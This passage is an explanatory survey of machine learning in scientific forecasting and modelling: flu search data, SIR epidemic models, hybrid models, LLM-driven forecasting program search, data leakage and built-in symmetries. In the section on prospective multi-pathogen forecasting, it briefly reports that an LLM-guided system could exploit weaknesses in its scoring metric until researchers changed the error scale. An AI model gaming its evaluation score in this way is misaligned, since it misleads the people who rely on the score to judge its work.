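With 50 million candidates, some queries will follow the flu by accident, and how many depends on the number of independent observations. If the flu record had 20 independent values, an unrelated query would have about a 1 in 30 million chance of a correlation above 0.9, so we would expect one or two such queries among the 50 million. With ten independent values, we would expect nearly 10,000. We would expect none if Google's 1,152 data points were independent, but they were far from independent because they came from a few winters and flu tends to rise and fall at similar times in neighbouring regions.

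Searches about high school basketball matched the flu data well because the basketball and flu seasons coincide, and Google's researchers had to remove such queries by hand. Lazer and colleagues described the original model as part flu detector and part winter detector, which would explain why it missed a spring wave of flu.

Winter explains the later overestimates less well. Lazer and colleagues suspected changes in how people searched, some of which Google caused. In 2011 it began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Both changes could lead healthy people to search for flu more often. News coverage of a bad flu season can do the same. The number of flu searches per sick person therefore varied, although the formula treated it as constant.

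The searches still contained useful information. When Lazer and colleagues combined Flu Trends with the delayed CDC data, the error was about a quarter lower than with the CDC data alone.

ARGO, which Yang, Santillana and Kou presented in 2015, makes fuller use of this combination. Its estimate for week t is

y(t) = μ + Σ αⱼ y(t − j) + Σ βᵢ xᵢ(t)

where the first sum covers the CDC's figures for the previous 52 weeks and the second covers 100 search queries. ARGO fits the coefficients again every week, using only the latest two years, so a query that stops following the flu gradually loses its influence. That leaves 153 coefficients to fit to 104 weeks of data, so the method adds a penalty that sets most of them to zero. ARGO was more accurate than every earlier model that used Google searches, including the last version of Flu Trends.

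Researchers are still working on using search data to forecast epidemics. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) uses cleaned-up search data as an extra input for forecasting flu hospitalisations one week ahead. Search data are available immediately, while official hospital figures take a week.

### The SIR equations

ARGO can estimate this week's flu, but it has no concept of infection, so it can't tell a health department what would happen if schools closed. The standard mechanistic model divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infectious and R who have recovered:

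dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The recovery rate γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. Suppose a city of one million has 990,000 susceptible and 1,000 infectious people, with β = 0.4 and γ = 0.2. In one day, about 396 people catch the disease and 200 recover, so the number of infectious people rises by about 196.

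Infections grow as long as each infectious person infects more than one other on average. That average, the reproduction number, is βS/(γN). It falls as people become immune, and with these rates the epidemic peaks when half the population is still susceptible.

Doctors can estimate γ by following patients, but β is much harder to estimate because it depends on weather, holidays, new variants and how often people meet.

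### A network for the transmission rate

A *universal differential equation* keeps the known terms of an equation and puts a neural network in place of an unknown one. Rackauckas and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. For an epidemic, we can keep the SIR equations and let a network determine β. Training works as follows:

1. The network receives the date and other information, such as temperature or how much people travel, and returns a value of β for each day.
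2. A solver uses these values to run the SIR equations from the start of the epidemic.
3. The program multiplies each day's new infections by the reporting rate ρ, the share of infections that appear in official counts.
4. It compares the result with the actual counts and trains the network through the solver, as in NeuralGCM.

A higher β on 1 March also raises infections on later days, so the case counts for the whole month help determine that day's β without anyone having to measure it directly.

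The equations guarantee that the number of people infected never exceeds the population, and that an outbreak slows down as it runs out of susceptible people. A curve fitted directly to the case counts guarantees neither.

But a network that can choose a new β every day can match almost any sequence of case counts, even if the SIR equations describe the disease badly. A network compensated for the nonsense river model in much the same way. The learned β is also hard to interpret, since its curve shows that transmission fell in April but not why. *LLM-Guided ODE Discovery and Parameter Inference from Small-Cohort Aggregate Data* (2026) makes this criticism of universal differential equations and has a language model propose explicit equations instead.

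### Two epidemics with the same case counts

The reporting rate, ρ, causes a deeper problem. If we halve ρ and double the numbers of new infections and infectious people, reported cases stay the same. So does the ratio of new infections to infectious people, which is βS/N in the SIR equations. Case counts therefore determine the product of β and the susceptible share, S/N, but not each separately.

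If everyone was susceptible at the start and C cases have been reported so far, the susceptible share is 1 − C/(ρN). This gives

β = (new infections per infectious person) / (1 − C/(ρN))

so every plausible reporting rate has its own curve of β that fits the counts exactly.

Suppose the city of one million has reported 50,000 cases, and daily cases have just stopped rising. With γ = 0.2, βS/N must now also be 0.2. The table compares two reporting rates.

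| | 10% of infections reported | 50% of infections reported |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cases so far | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Actual infections so far | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Share still susceptible | 50% | 90% |
| β at the start | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| β now | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Why cases stopped rising | immunity | fewer contacts |
| Reproduction number if β returns to 0.40 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

In the first city, people never changed their behaviour, and half of them are no longer susceptible. In the second, people cut their risky contacts by 44 per cent, and most could still catch the disease. If both cities lift all restrictions, little changes in the first, but cases in the second start doubling about every four days.

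More weeks of case counts wouldn't settle the matter, because the network could adjust β to fit those too. If we required β to be constant, only the 10 per cent reporting rate would fit, but we would be assuming that β is constant rather than learning it from the data. Testing a random sample of people for antibodies would be better. Out of 100 people, about 50 would test positive in the first city and about 10 in the second.

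McCormick gives a historical example of the same difficulty. In the nineteenth century, many doctors believed that foul air caused epidemics. Bad smells did predict disease, and cleaning up cities often did improve health, so the everyday evidence fitted both the foul-air theory and germ theory. More records of the same kind couldn't have shown which was right. Germ theory became convincing when new evidence separated exposure to microbes from exposure to bad air.

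### Recent hybrids and what they had to beat

*Turning mechanistic models into forecasters by using machine learning* (Chakraborty, Wang and Ramazi, 2026) takes a similar approach without a neural network. The method builds an equation from a few terms selected from a list of candidates, then refits the most important coefficients in short time windows so that they can change over time. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicts future values of these coefficients from the weather, and the equation uses them to make a forecast.

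The researchers tested the method on two simulated systems, including an SIR epidemic, and on real data on greenhouse gases and lake bacteria. They report average errors below 6 per cent for forecasts up to a month ahead, and better results than two purely data-driven models on most of the data sets.

The epidemic test is weak evidence, though. The data-driven models had to predict infections from the weather alone, while the hybrid started from the current state of the epidemic. In the simulation, the weather had no effect on transmission, so the data-driven models had almost no useful information. A fairer comparison would have been a forecast that next month's infections will equal today's, or an autoregressive model like ARGO without the search data. The hybrid also learned from the number of susceptible people, which health agencies can't observe directly.

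*Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* (2022) combines many versions of a simple mechanistic model, using decision trees that learn how to weight each version's predictions. On past flu seasons, the method was about as good as other teams' models. In the CDC's 2022 forecasting challenge, where nobody knew the outcome in advance, it beat every other entry, including the combined forecast of all the teams. That result covers only one season, but it is better evidence than a simulation.

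Health officials also want to know what an intervention would do. Meir, Linial and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Hybrid Mechanistic Models for Robust Estimation of Time-Dependent Intervention Outcomes*, built a hybrid for such questions and tested it on a pendulum and on doses of the anaesthetic propofol. They divide the rate of change of a system into four parts:

rate of change = known dynamics + learned correction + (known effect + learned correction) × intervention

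For propofol, the known parts come from standard equations for how the drug spreads through and leaves the body. The researchers separate the effect of the dose from everything else, hoping to predict the effects of doses unlike those in the training data. They report that the hybrid model outperformed both a purely mechanistic and a purely data-driven model, especially outside the training range.

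To stop the learned part from taking over, as it did in some river models, Meir and colleagues train in two stages when the physical parameters are unknown. They first train a network to estimate the parameters from simulations, where the true values are known. They then freeze that network and train only the corrections on real data. The method still works only if the data can identify the parameters. For example, a pendulum's swing doesn't depend on its mass unless something pushes it, so data on free swings can't reveal the mass.

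The method also assumes that the intervention was planned in advance and didn't depend on the system's state. This is reasonable for a fixed schedule of doses but usually false for epidemics, because governments close schools when cases are rising. A model that doesn't account for this could predict that closing schools makes epidemics worse.

### Forecast hubs and the strength of averages

Epidemic forecasters have an unusually good way to test new methods. The CDC has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, every year since 2013, and researchers have set up similar *forecast hubs* for COVID-19 and other diseases. Each week, teams submit forecasts in a standard format before the outcome is known. The hub scores the forecasts and combines them into an ensemble.

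The US COVID-19 hub collects forecasts of hospital admissions in 52 states and territories for the current week and the next three. Forecasters must give a range of possible values, which the hub grades with the *weighted interval score*, where lower is better. For a single 90 per cent interval, the score is the width of the interval plus 20 times the distance by which the outcome misses it. If a team forecasts 80 to 120 admissions, it scores 40 for an outcome of 100 and 240 for an outcome of 130. The score therefore penalises very wide intervals as well as narrow ones that miss the outcome by a lot.

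Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared an ensemble of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's forecasts with 27 individual models that forecast COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, and about a third of the individual models did no better than a naive baseline.

Averaging works because different models make partly different mistakes. If 20 equally good models have errors with a correlation of 0.5, the typical error of their average is about 28 per cent smaller than that of any one model. Adding more than 20 hardly helps, because the mistakes the models share don't cancel. A new hybrid therefore has to be much better than a typical model to beat the ensemble. Comparing it with one or two neural networks doesn't show that it is that much better.

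### Google's program search

The hubs have also become a test for AI systems that write scientific software. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, presented Google's system, ERA. It starts with a forecasting program and a score to improve. A language model rewrites the program, the system runs the new version on past data, and the result joins a growing tree of programs. To decide which program to rewrite next, ERA chooses the one with the highest value of

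rank + c × (1/n) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this program)

where the rank is higher for better programs, n is the number of programs so far and c is a constant. The second term falls each time the system builds on a program, so ERA also returns to versions it has neglected. The scores usually stop improving after 300 to 1,000 programs.

For each forecast date in the 2024–25 season, ERA selected a model using the previous six weeks. Its average score was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble. The researchers also had it reproduce eight models from other teams using only short descriptions, and six of its versions beat the originals. It then combined pairs of models, and 11 of the 26 combinations beat both of the models they combined. In total, 14 of its strategies beat the ensemble, although this comparison covered only three weekly forecast dates.

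Most of the winning programs combined existing methods, often pairing a seasonal average or a simple autoregressive model with a more complex method. One successful hybrid joined a model of how infections spread to a purely statistical one.

However, the comparison with the ensemble was unfair. Hospitals often report late, so the figure for the latest week may rise from 80 to 100 after the forecast date. The teams in the hub had only the first figure, while ERA received the corrected one. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure later changed:

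| Later change in the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |
| All forecasts | 100% | 0.89 |

Where the figures hardly changed, ERA and the ensemble performed equally well. The forecasts made on 28 December 2024, when holiday delays were severe, accounted for 28 per cent of ERA's total advantage. Bracher and Funk conclude that data leakage explains virtually all of that total advantage. Matching the ensemble was still impressive for an automated system.

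The next test avoided this problem by running in real time. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes forecasts submitted during the 2025–26 season for flu, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV. The team averaged many machine-written models instead of selecting one. Their ensemble consistently matched or beat the CDC's hub ensembles, and according to Bracher and Funk it finished first for all three diseases. It did well even for RSV, which had little past data.

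This is strong evidence that AI systems can now write forecasting software at least as good as that of the best human teams. But it covers only one season, and Bracher and Funk note that the relative performance of models can vary a lot over time. The result also confirms the value of averaging, since Google's system, which beat an ensemble, was also an ensemble.

Some of the success depended on careful scoring. In tests on past data, Martinson and colleagues found that measuring errors on a logarithmic scale kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the score. On this scale, a 10 per cent error counts equally in a large state and a small one. They also used an automated judge to check that programs meant to implement a scientific theory actually did so.

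### Language models that propose mechanisms

ERA searches for programs that predict well. Aygün and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from scientific discovery, which also requires reasoning about causes. Macke, Gedon and Wahl work on scientific discovery. Their article *Teaching AI to build scientific models*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, divides the task into constraining, building and interpreting models.

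The same researchers and two colleagues had already developed ModelSMC, described in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026). ModelSMC maintains a population of candidate simulators, each a program that represents a possible mechanism. In each round, a language model rewrites some of the programs. The method then estimates how probable the real data are under each program and keeps more copies of the better candidates.

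To calculate this probability, ModelSMC averages over all plausible parameter values instead of choosing the best ones:

p(data | model) = ∫ p(data | model, θ) p(θ) dθ

This penalises models that could explain anything. Suppose one model allows ten equally likely outcomes and another allows a hundred. If both allow the actual outcome, its probability is 0.1 under the first model and only 0.01 under the second.

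In one test, Wahl and colleagues took a published model of how the kidneys regulate potassium and replaced the part for the hormone aldosterone with a constant. ModelSMC had to infer the missing part from only 40 numbers, the potassium and aldosterone levels at five times under each of four diets. It consistently found feedback mechanisms close to the one the researchers had removed.

Forty numbers would be far too few to train a neural network from scratch, so most of the knowledge must have come from elsewhere. The prompt and the rest of the kidney model supplied some of it. The language model had also learned from a large body of scientific text, which may have included the original paper, published in 2022. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the system could find a mechanism that nobody had thought of, a question Wahl and colleagues leave open. DiscoverPhysics provides better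 evidence, because language models found laws in its invented worlds that they couldn't have remembered. But they could run new experiments in those worlds, whereas ModelSMC had to work with existing data.

A simpler version of ModelSMC that kept revising a single program fit the data better, by median score, on all three tests, which also included a simulated SIR epidemic and recordings from real neurons. But keeping a population of programs shows which explanations remain possible. For the neurons, models with an additional slow potassium current ranked first in nine of ten runs, but several combinations with other currents explained the recordings about equally well.

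### Published knowledge and missing measurements

Language models can now supply much of the domain knowledge that forecasters used to add by hand, including the SIR equations, the usual seasonal patterns and the methods of rival teams. They can also test hundreds of combinations of these in the time a person needs to test a few. This helps most when the relevant knowledge exists but is scattered across the literature, as in the hub forecasts and probably the kidney test.

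Language models can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. One could easily write programs for both epidemics in the table, since immunity and reduced contacts are standard explanations, but both programs would fit the case counts. McCormick warns that language models tend to turn several possible explanations into a single fluent story. Readers may then think that story is established even though the data don't favor it over the alternatives. McCormick recommends reporting which mechanisms remain possible and what evidence would distinguish them. ModelSMC does the first of these.

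*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a system from the 2000s that studied yeast genes. Adam kept a list of competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. Epidemiologists can't experiment on a city so freely, but a similar AI system could still recommend an antibody survey before anyone relied on its forecast of what would happen when restrictions end.

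## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ in so many ways that almost any explanation of machine learning's failures fits at least one of them. The table below compares them, using the best-known experiment in each. Weather and climate have separate rows because researchers used the same data to study two different questions.

| Case | Records | Independent observations | Closeness of test to training | Strength of theory | Strongest baseline | Effect of adding knowledge |
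|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary orbits | 20 billion "words" | 10 million solar systems | Close for positions, but forces were a new task | Complete | Newton's law | Large: some networks computed forces |
| Aftershocks | 4.7 million cubes of rock | About 90 mainshocks | Other mainshocks, some of them neighbours | A few empirical rules | A formula with distance and slip; ETAS | Better forecasts in newer hybrids |
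| Gene knockdowns | 300,000 cells | 300 knockdowns, one cell line | Often far: new genes or new cell lines | Weak | Averages and linear models | Mixed; responses measured in other cells helped most |
| Drug binding | Up to 19,000 complexes | Far fewer, because many are near-repeats | Close in early tests, far in later ones | Strong but slow to compute | Docking; free energy simulation | Fewer impossible poses, but no more correct ones |
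| Weather | 57,000 snapshots | About 1,000 global states, each with many storms | Close, except for the most extreme storms | Strong, with gaps such as clouds | Physical ensemble | Small |
| Climate | The same 57,000 | One warming of less than 1 °C | Far | Strong, with the same gaps | Linear pattern scaling; physical models | Plausible for 2 °C of ocean warming, not for 4 °C |
| River flow | About 3 million river-days | Up to 531 basins | New rivers, mostly similar to the old ones | Rough for a whole basin | Bucket model fitted to each river | Little, except perhaps in extreme floods |
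| Fluid equations | Almost none | Not applicable | Same equation and region | Exact | Standard solver | Replaced data but made training difficult |
| Epidemics | 50 million queries, 1,152 data points | A few winters | Close at first, then a pandemic | Good, except for the transmission rate | Delayed official reports; ensembles | Ruled out impossible epidemics but not wrong explanations |

### Testing the explanations against the cases

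The number of independent observations predicts whether a model will succeed better than the number of records, which has almost no predictive value. Models trained on one warming, a few winters and 90 mainshocks were all disappointing. But a shortage of observations can't be the whole explanation, because the orbit network trained on ten million solar systems and still predicted forces badly, while 531 basins were enough for a model to beat the theory on rivers without flow data.

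What the observations cover matters more than how many there are. The cyclone experiment shows this most clearly, because networks trained without the strong cyclones failed on category 5 storms, while those trained without an equal number of randomly chosen snapshots did not. Similarly, in drug binding, co-folding models did worse on unfamiliar complexes, but docking did not.

Extrapolation doesn't explain every failure. The network trained on the convection equation failed within the region of space and time it was trained on. The large network for predicting aftershocks did no better than a simple formula, even on ordinary test earthquakes.

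Any failure can be blamed on unmeasured variables, but we can sometimes rule them out. The river network beat the bucket models using only weather and basin data, so unmeasured variables can't explain why the bucket models did worse. The "oracles" suggest that they don't explain the failures on new knockdowns in a familiar cell line either. In the epidemic example, however, no model could separate immunity from reduced contacts without another measurement.

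The wrong training objective best explains the failures in the two cases with complete theories. In the orbit case, the network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that computed forces. In the convection case, the same network succeeded once researchers raised the convection speed in stages.

Hogg and Villar (2024) argue in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?* that this mismatch is general. Machine learning researchers judge a model by its predictions on held-out data, whereas natural scientists mostly want to know about hidden structure, such as forces or the interior of the Sun. Hogg and Villar write that the expansion of the universe would not have seemed an important discovery if Hubble and Humason had only announced a network that predicted the measurements of new galaxies. This is a good criticism of the orbit network, but it matters much less for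 a flood warning, which is useful even if the model reveals nothing about rivers.

Flawed evaluation explains why published claims exceeded the models' performance better than it explains why the models failed. Correcting the flaws favoured the simple method in some cases but not all. A fairer baseline removed the aftershock network's advantage, and accounting for revised hospital data removed nearly all of Google's lead in past flu and COVID-19 forecasts. But when researchers averaged out the noise in a climate benchmark, a deep network overtook the linear emulator on precipitation.

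Poor data coverage is the most common cause of failure across the cases, including aftershocks, gene knockdowns, drug binding and climate. The training objective matters most where the theory is already complete, and missing measurements matter most in epidemics.

### Data leakage in 30 fields

Eight cases can't show how common flawed evaluation is. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields. They found 22 such reviews in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers, and data leakage appeared in every review. They divide it into eight kinds:

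- having no separate test set;
- preparing the training and test data together, for example when filling in missing values;
- using the test data to help choose the model's inputs;
- having duplicates in both sets;
- using an input that gives away the answer, such as blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure;
- training on data from after the test period;
- putting related cases in both sets, such as tissue samples from the same patient;
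- testing on unrepresentative cases, as when a study of autism leaves out borderline diagnoses.

The last kind is leakage only in a broad sense, because no information about the test cases reaches the model. But it still makes the score a poor measure of what the scientists wanted to know.

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running list by the same researchers, included 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers. These numbers don't give an error rate for science as a whole, since the reviews covered different fields in different ways. The true total is probably higher, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

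Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code for one subject, the prediction of civil wars. Political scientists had reported that complex models such as random forests predicted wars far better than logistic regression, the same method that matched the large network in the aftershock case. A search found 124 papers, of which 12 predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in all four papers that claimed complex models were better, and in none of the other eight. Some of the four had filled in missing values incorrectly, and one had used inputs that were proxies for the outcome.

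After the leakage was corrected, the complex models in three of the papers were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The complex models here gained more from the false patterns that leakage created, though leakage can help simple models too.

Another of the 12 papers shows that a small test set can leave results inconclusive even without leakage. Its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of civil war. The model's AUC was 0.85, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the competing models. Nine of the 12 papers reported no significance test or uncertainty for such comparisons.

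Civil war is one subject, and Kapoor and Narayanan chose it because the claims for complex models were so strong. A much broader survey gives a more favourable picture of machine learning. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, gathered 2,507 published comparisons from 27 disciplines, covering papers from 2000 to early 2025. They compared AI methods with traditional statistics and with scientific computing, such as physical simulations:

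| Result for AI | Against statistics | Against scientific computing |
|---|---|---|
| Better and cheaper to compute | 13.9% | 41.1% |
| Better but more expensive | 59.6% | 6.7% |
| Worse but cheaper | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Worse and more expensive | 23.6% | 7.4% |

AI was more accurate in about 74 per cent of the comparisons with statistics and 48 per cent of those with scientific computing. Among comparisons with scientific computing published since 2020, it was more accurate in more than half. The disappointments in the eight cases are therefore not typical of published results.

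However, Manso and colleagues accepted the baselines in the literature as they were. If weak baselines are as common elsewhere as they are in fluid dynamics, the true shares are lower. Comparisons between disciplines may be more reliable. AI both performed better and used fewer resources in 38 per cent of comparisons in Earth and space science but only 22 per cent in physical modelling, although the mix of baseline methods was almost the same. Manso and colleagues suggest that the baseline methods may be more mature in some fields, or the data easier to learn from.

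### How much data a correct assumption saves

If poor coverage is the main problem, scientific knowledge should help by making each observation cover more. Theorists have worked out how much one kind of knowledge, *symmetry*, helps. A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves the answer the same. If a molecule contains four identical atoms, for example, swapping any of them doesn't change its energy. The 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rearrange the atoms form a *symmetry group* of size 24. A model without this symmetry built in has to learn from data that all 24 arrangements have the same energy, while a model with it learns about all of them from one example.

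Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved how much this saves for kernel regression, a method that bases predictions on similarity to the training examples. Apart from constants, the squared error shrinks in proportion to

(σ² / (|G| × n))^(s/(s + d/2))

where n is the number of examples, σ² is the noise in them, |G| is the size of the symmetry group, d is the number of dimensions of the input and s measures how smooth the true function is. The formula contains only the product of |G| and n, so 100 examples with the symmetry built in are worth 2,400 without it. If s equals d, the exponent is 2/3, and building in the symmetry reduces the error from the same 100 examples by a factor of about 8.

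A model gains the full factor of 24 only with enough data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) proves for a similar setting that knowing the symmetry always helps, but the gain approaches the size of the symmetry group only as the number of examples grows.

A continuous symmetry, such as rotation, can save even more data because it reduces the number of dimensions, d. Suppose we want to learn the temperature everywhere on a planet. If we know that it depends only on latitude, d falls from 2 to 1. With s = 2, reducing the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data without this knowledge and 18 times with it.

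These theorems assume independent examples and apply to kernel methods, although some very wide neural networks behave similarly. The basic idea helps explain why weather models can learn so much from storms in different places.

### What a wrong assumption costs

Building a correct symmetry into a model acts like extra data, but building in a wrong one creates an error that no amount of data can remove. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that treats every image and its upside-down copy as the same, and so can't distinguish a 6 from a 9. If all ten digits are equally common, the network will misread at least 10 per cent of the images, because it can get at most half of the 6s and 9s right.

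A model that predicts a number can't reduce its squared error below the variance among the cases it wrongly treats as the same. Suppose a model assumes that aftershocks spread equally in all directions. At some distance from the rupture, half of the area lies along the fault and has 10 aftershocks a week, and the other half lies across it and has 2. The model's best single prediction for that distance is 6, which is wrong by 4 everywhere, so its squared error will be 16 however many earthquakes it trains on.

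A slightly wrong assumption can still be worth making when data are scarce. Suppose a flexible model has a squared error of 240/n after n examples, and a model with a slightly wrong assumption has an error of 10/n + 0.1:

| Examples | Flexible model | Model with the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 2,300 | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| 100,000 | 0.0024 | 0.1001 |

The assumption helps greatly at first, but with enough data it becomes the main source of error. Something similar probably happened in river modeling, where the bucket models' crude representation of a basin became a handicap once a network could learn from hundreds of rivers.

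Scientists have to choose some assumptions to build into a learning method. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a discussion of AI in fundamental physics, cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no method works well on every problem. A method with few assumptions can't be misled by incorrect physics, but it needs more data and may learn false patterns.

### The bitter lesson and its limits

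In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building human knowledge into their systems. This helps in the short term, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and general methods that can use more of it eventually outperform. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion while most researchers were trying to imitate human understanding of the game. Sutton says that systems should discover even symmetries for themselves.

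The examples support a slightly weaker conclusion. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks are still built with certain invariances and with convolution, which applies the same operation across an image. More importantly, a chess or Go program is given the exact rules and can play against itself as often as its computer allows, so more computation produces more data.

In science, more computing power rarely brings more real data. A seismologist with a thousand times as much computing power still has the same number of great earthquakes to study. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) makes this point about physics, where labelled examples can be scarce by nature and simulations may not match real measurements. It recommends using known symmetries and conservation laws as a more reliable way to reduce error than scale alone. *Common Task Framework For a Critical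 Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025) introduces a benchmark with deliberately small data sets because engineers often have little data. Its developers acknowledge that this prevents large models from performing at their best.

Learned force fields are a good place to test the bitter lesson, because researchers can generate more examples by running quantum calculations. The physical laws have an exact symmetry: rotating a molecule rotates the forces and leaves the energy unchanged. In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained networks on up to 34 million examples. The networks with more of this symmetry built in improved faster as computation increased, so their lead grew, which is the opposite of what the bitter lesson predicts. Adding the symmetry as a penalty in the training objective did not seem to give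 the same benefit.

Other evidence favours Sutton. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh themselves cite the success of AlphaFold 3, which dropped the built-in rotational symmetry of AlphaFold 2. The review *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the advantage of built-in symmetry often disappears when researchers compare networks with equal numbers of parameters. It treats whether such built-in knowledge still helps at the largest scales as an open question.

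Creed and colleagues also report that models trained on 400,000 carefully chosen examples matched or beat models trained on a set 250 times larger. They suggest that today's large data sets are often noisy and consist mainly of structures close to equilibrium, which provide little information about how atoms behave far from it. The larger set did include structures far from equilibrium, so noise may be the better explanation here. Scientists used their knowledge to choose the data for the smaller set, and the network could remain as general as Sutton would like.

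Some observers, including Albergotti (2026) in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, think biologists are now learning the bitter lesson too. Albergotti compares them with the AI experts whose own knowledge got in the way of progress. The gene-knockdown results only partly support this view. Illumina won with a billion-cell atlas, which supports scaling up, but 100 million undisturbed cells had helped very little. Spending money on more data helps much more when the new data cover the question.

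### Data that can tell mechanisms apart

McCormick makes this argument about explanations as well as predictions, using Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed plants that differed in seed shape and colour, then crossed the offspring with one another. In the next generation, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds appear in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's theory of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a nonsense theory in which every seed, whatever its parents, has a three-quarters chance of being round and a separate three-quarters chance of being yellow. A million more seeds from the same cross would fit both theories equally well.

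Crossing the hybrid plants with wrinkled green ones distinguishes the two theories. Mendel's theory predicts that each type will make up 25 per cent of the offspring, while the nonsense theory still predicts 56 per cent round yellow.

McCormick simulated the crosses and trained 60 small neural networks on the first kind of data and another 60 on data from four labelled crosses. All of them predicted the outcome of the cross with wrinkled green plants. To measure disagreement, McCormick added up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the group's average. Among the networks with nearly the best test scores in their group, the average disagreement was 0.095 with the first kind of data and 0.029 with the labelled crosses. The lower disagreement was expected because the second group had trained on that cross. It is more useful to know that networks in the first group disagreed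 about the new cross even though their test scores were almost the same.

McCormick argues that larger data sets will reveal the right mechanism only if they add new conditions, interventions or measurements, as an antibody survey would in the epidemic example.

In *Instrumented data for causal scientific machine learning*, Wilke (2026) proposes building such contrasts into the training data. Each example would include an observation, a physical simulation fitted to it, the uncertainty in that simulation, and variations that researchers can run. For a photograph of a metal bracket, for instance, they could simulate doubling the load or making the bracket of stainless steel. A network trained on these variations would learn the effects of changes as well as what tends to occur together.

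This idea is promising for engineering, where the equations are good, but much of it is untested. The answers are only as reliable as the simulation, and Wilke acknowledges that errors in fitting the simulation to the photograph carry over into the answers. Hogg and Villar warn more generally that networks trained to imitate simulations can amplify confirmation bias. An epidemic simulation that assumes the wrong reporting rate, for example, would produce thousands of consistent examples of the wrong explanation.

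### Why mathematics advanced faster

AI systems advanced much faster in mathematics in 2026 than in most of the eight cases. One likely reason is the time and money needed to check an answer, which *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares across fields. In mathematics and in searches for better computer programs, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and check each one quickly and at almost no cost. Such methods have improved the best known bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and often gives only part of the answer.

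Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right. If a computer can check each proof in a second, it will find the right one in less than three hours. If a laboratory needs a week for each test and can run 100 at a time, it will take almost two years. If the laboratory test also approves 5 per cent of bad candidates, the biologists will have about 500 false leads along with the right answer and will need more experiments to tell them apart. A proof checker such as Lean doesn't have this problem if someone has stated the theorem correctly.

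Mathematics also avoids most of the other difficulties in the table. The axioms and definitions are fully known, no important variable is left unmeasured, and a valid proof stays valid. Computation can therefore replace experiments, as it does in chess, so mathematics suits Sutton's argument unusually well.

Easy checks help in science too, but only if they measure the right thing. The first Virtual Cell Challenge had a public leaderboard that returned scores quickly, and some teams used it to learn how to game the score.
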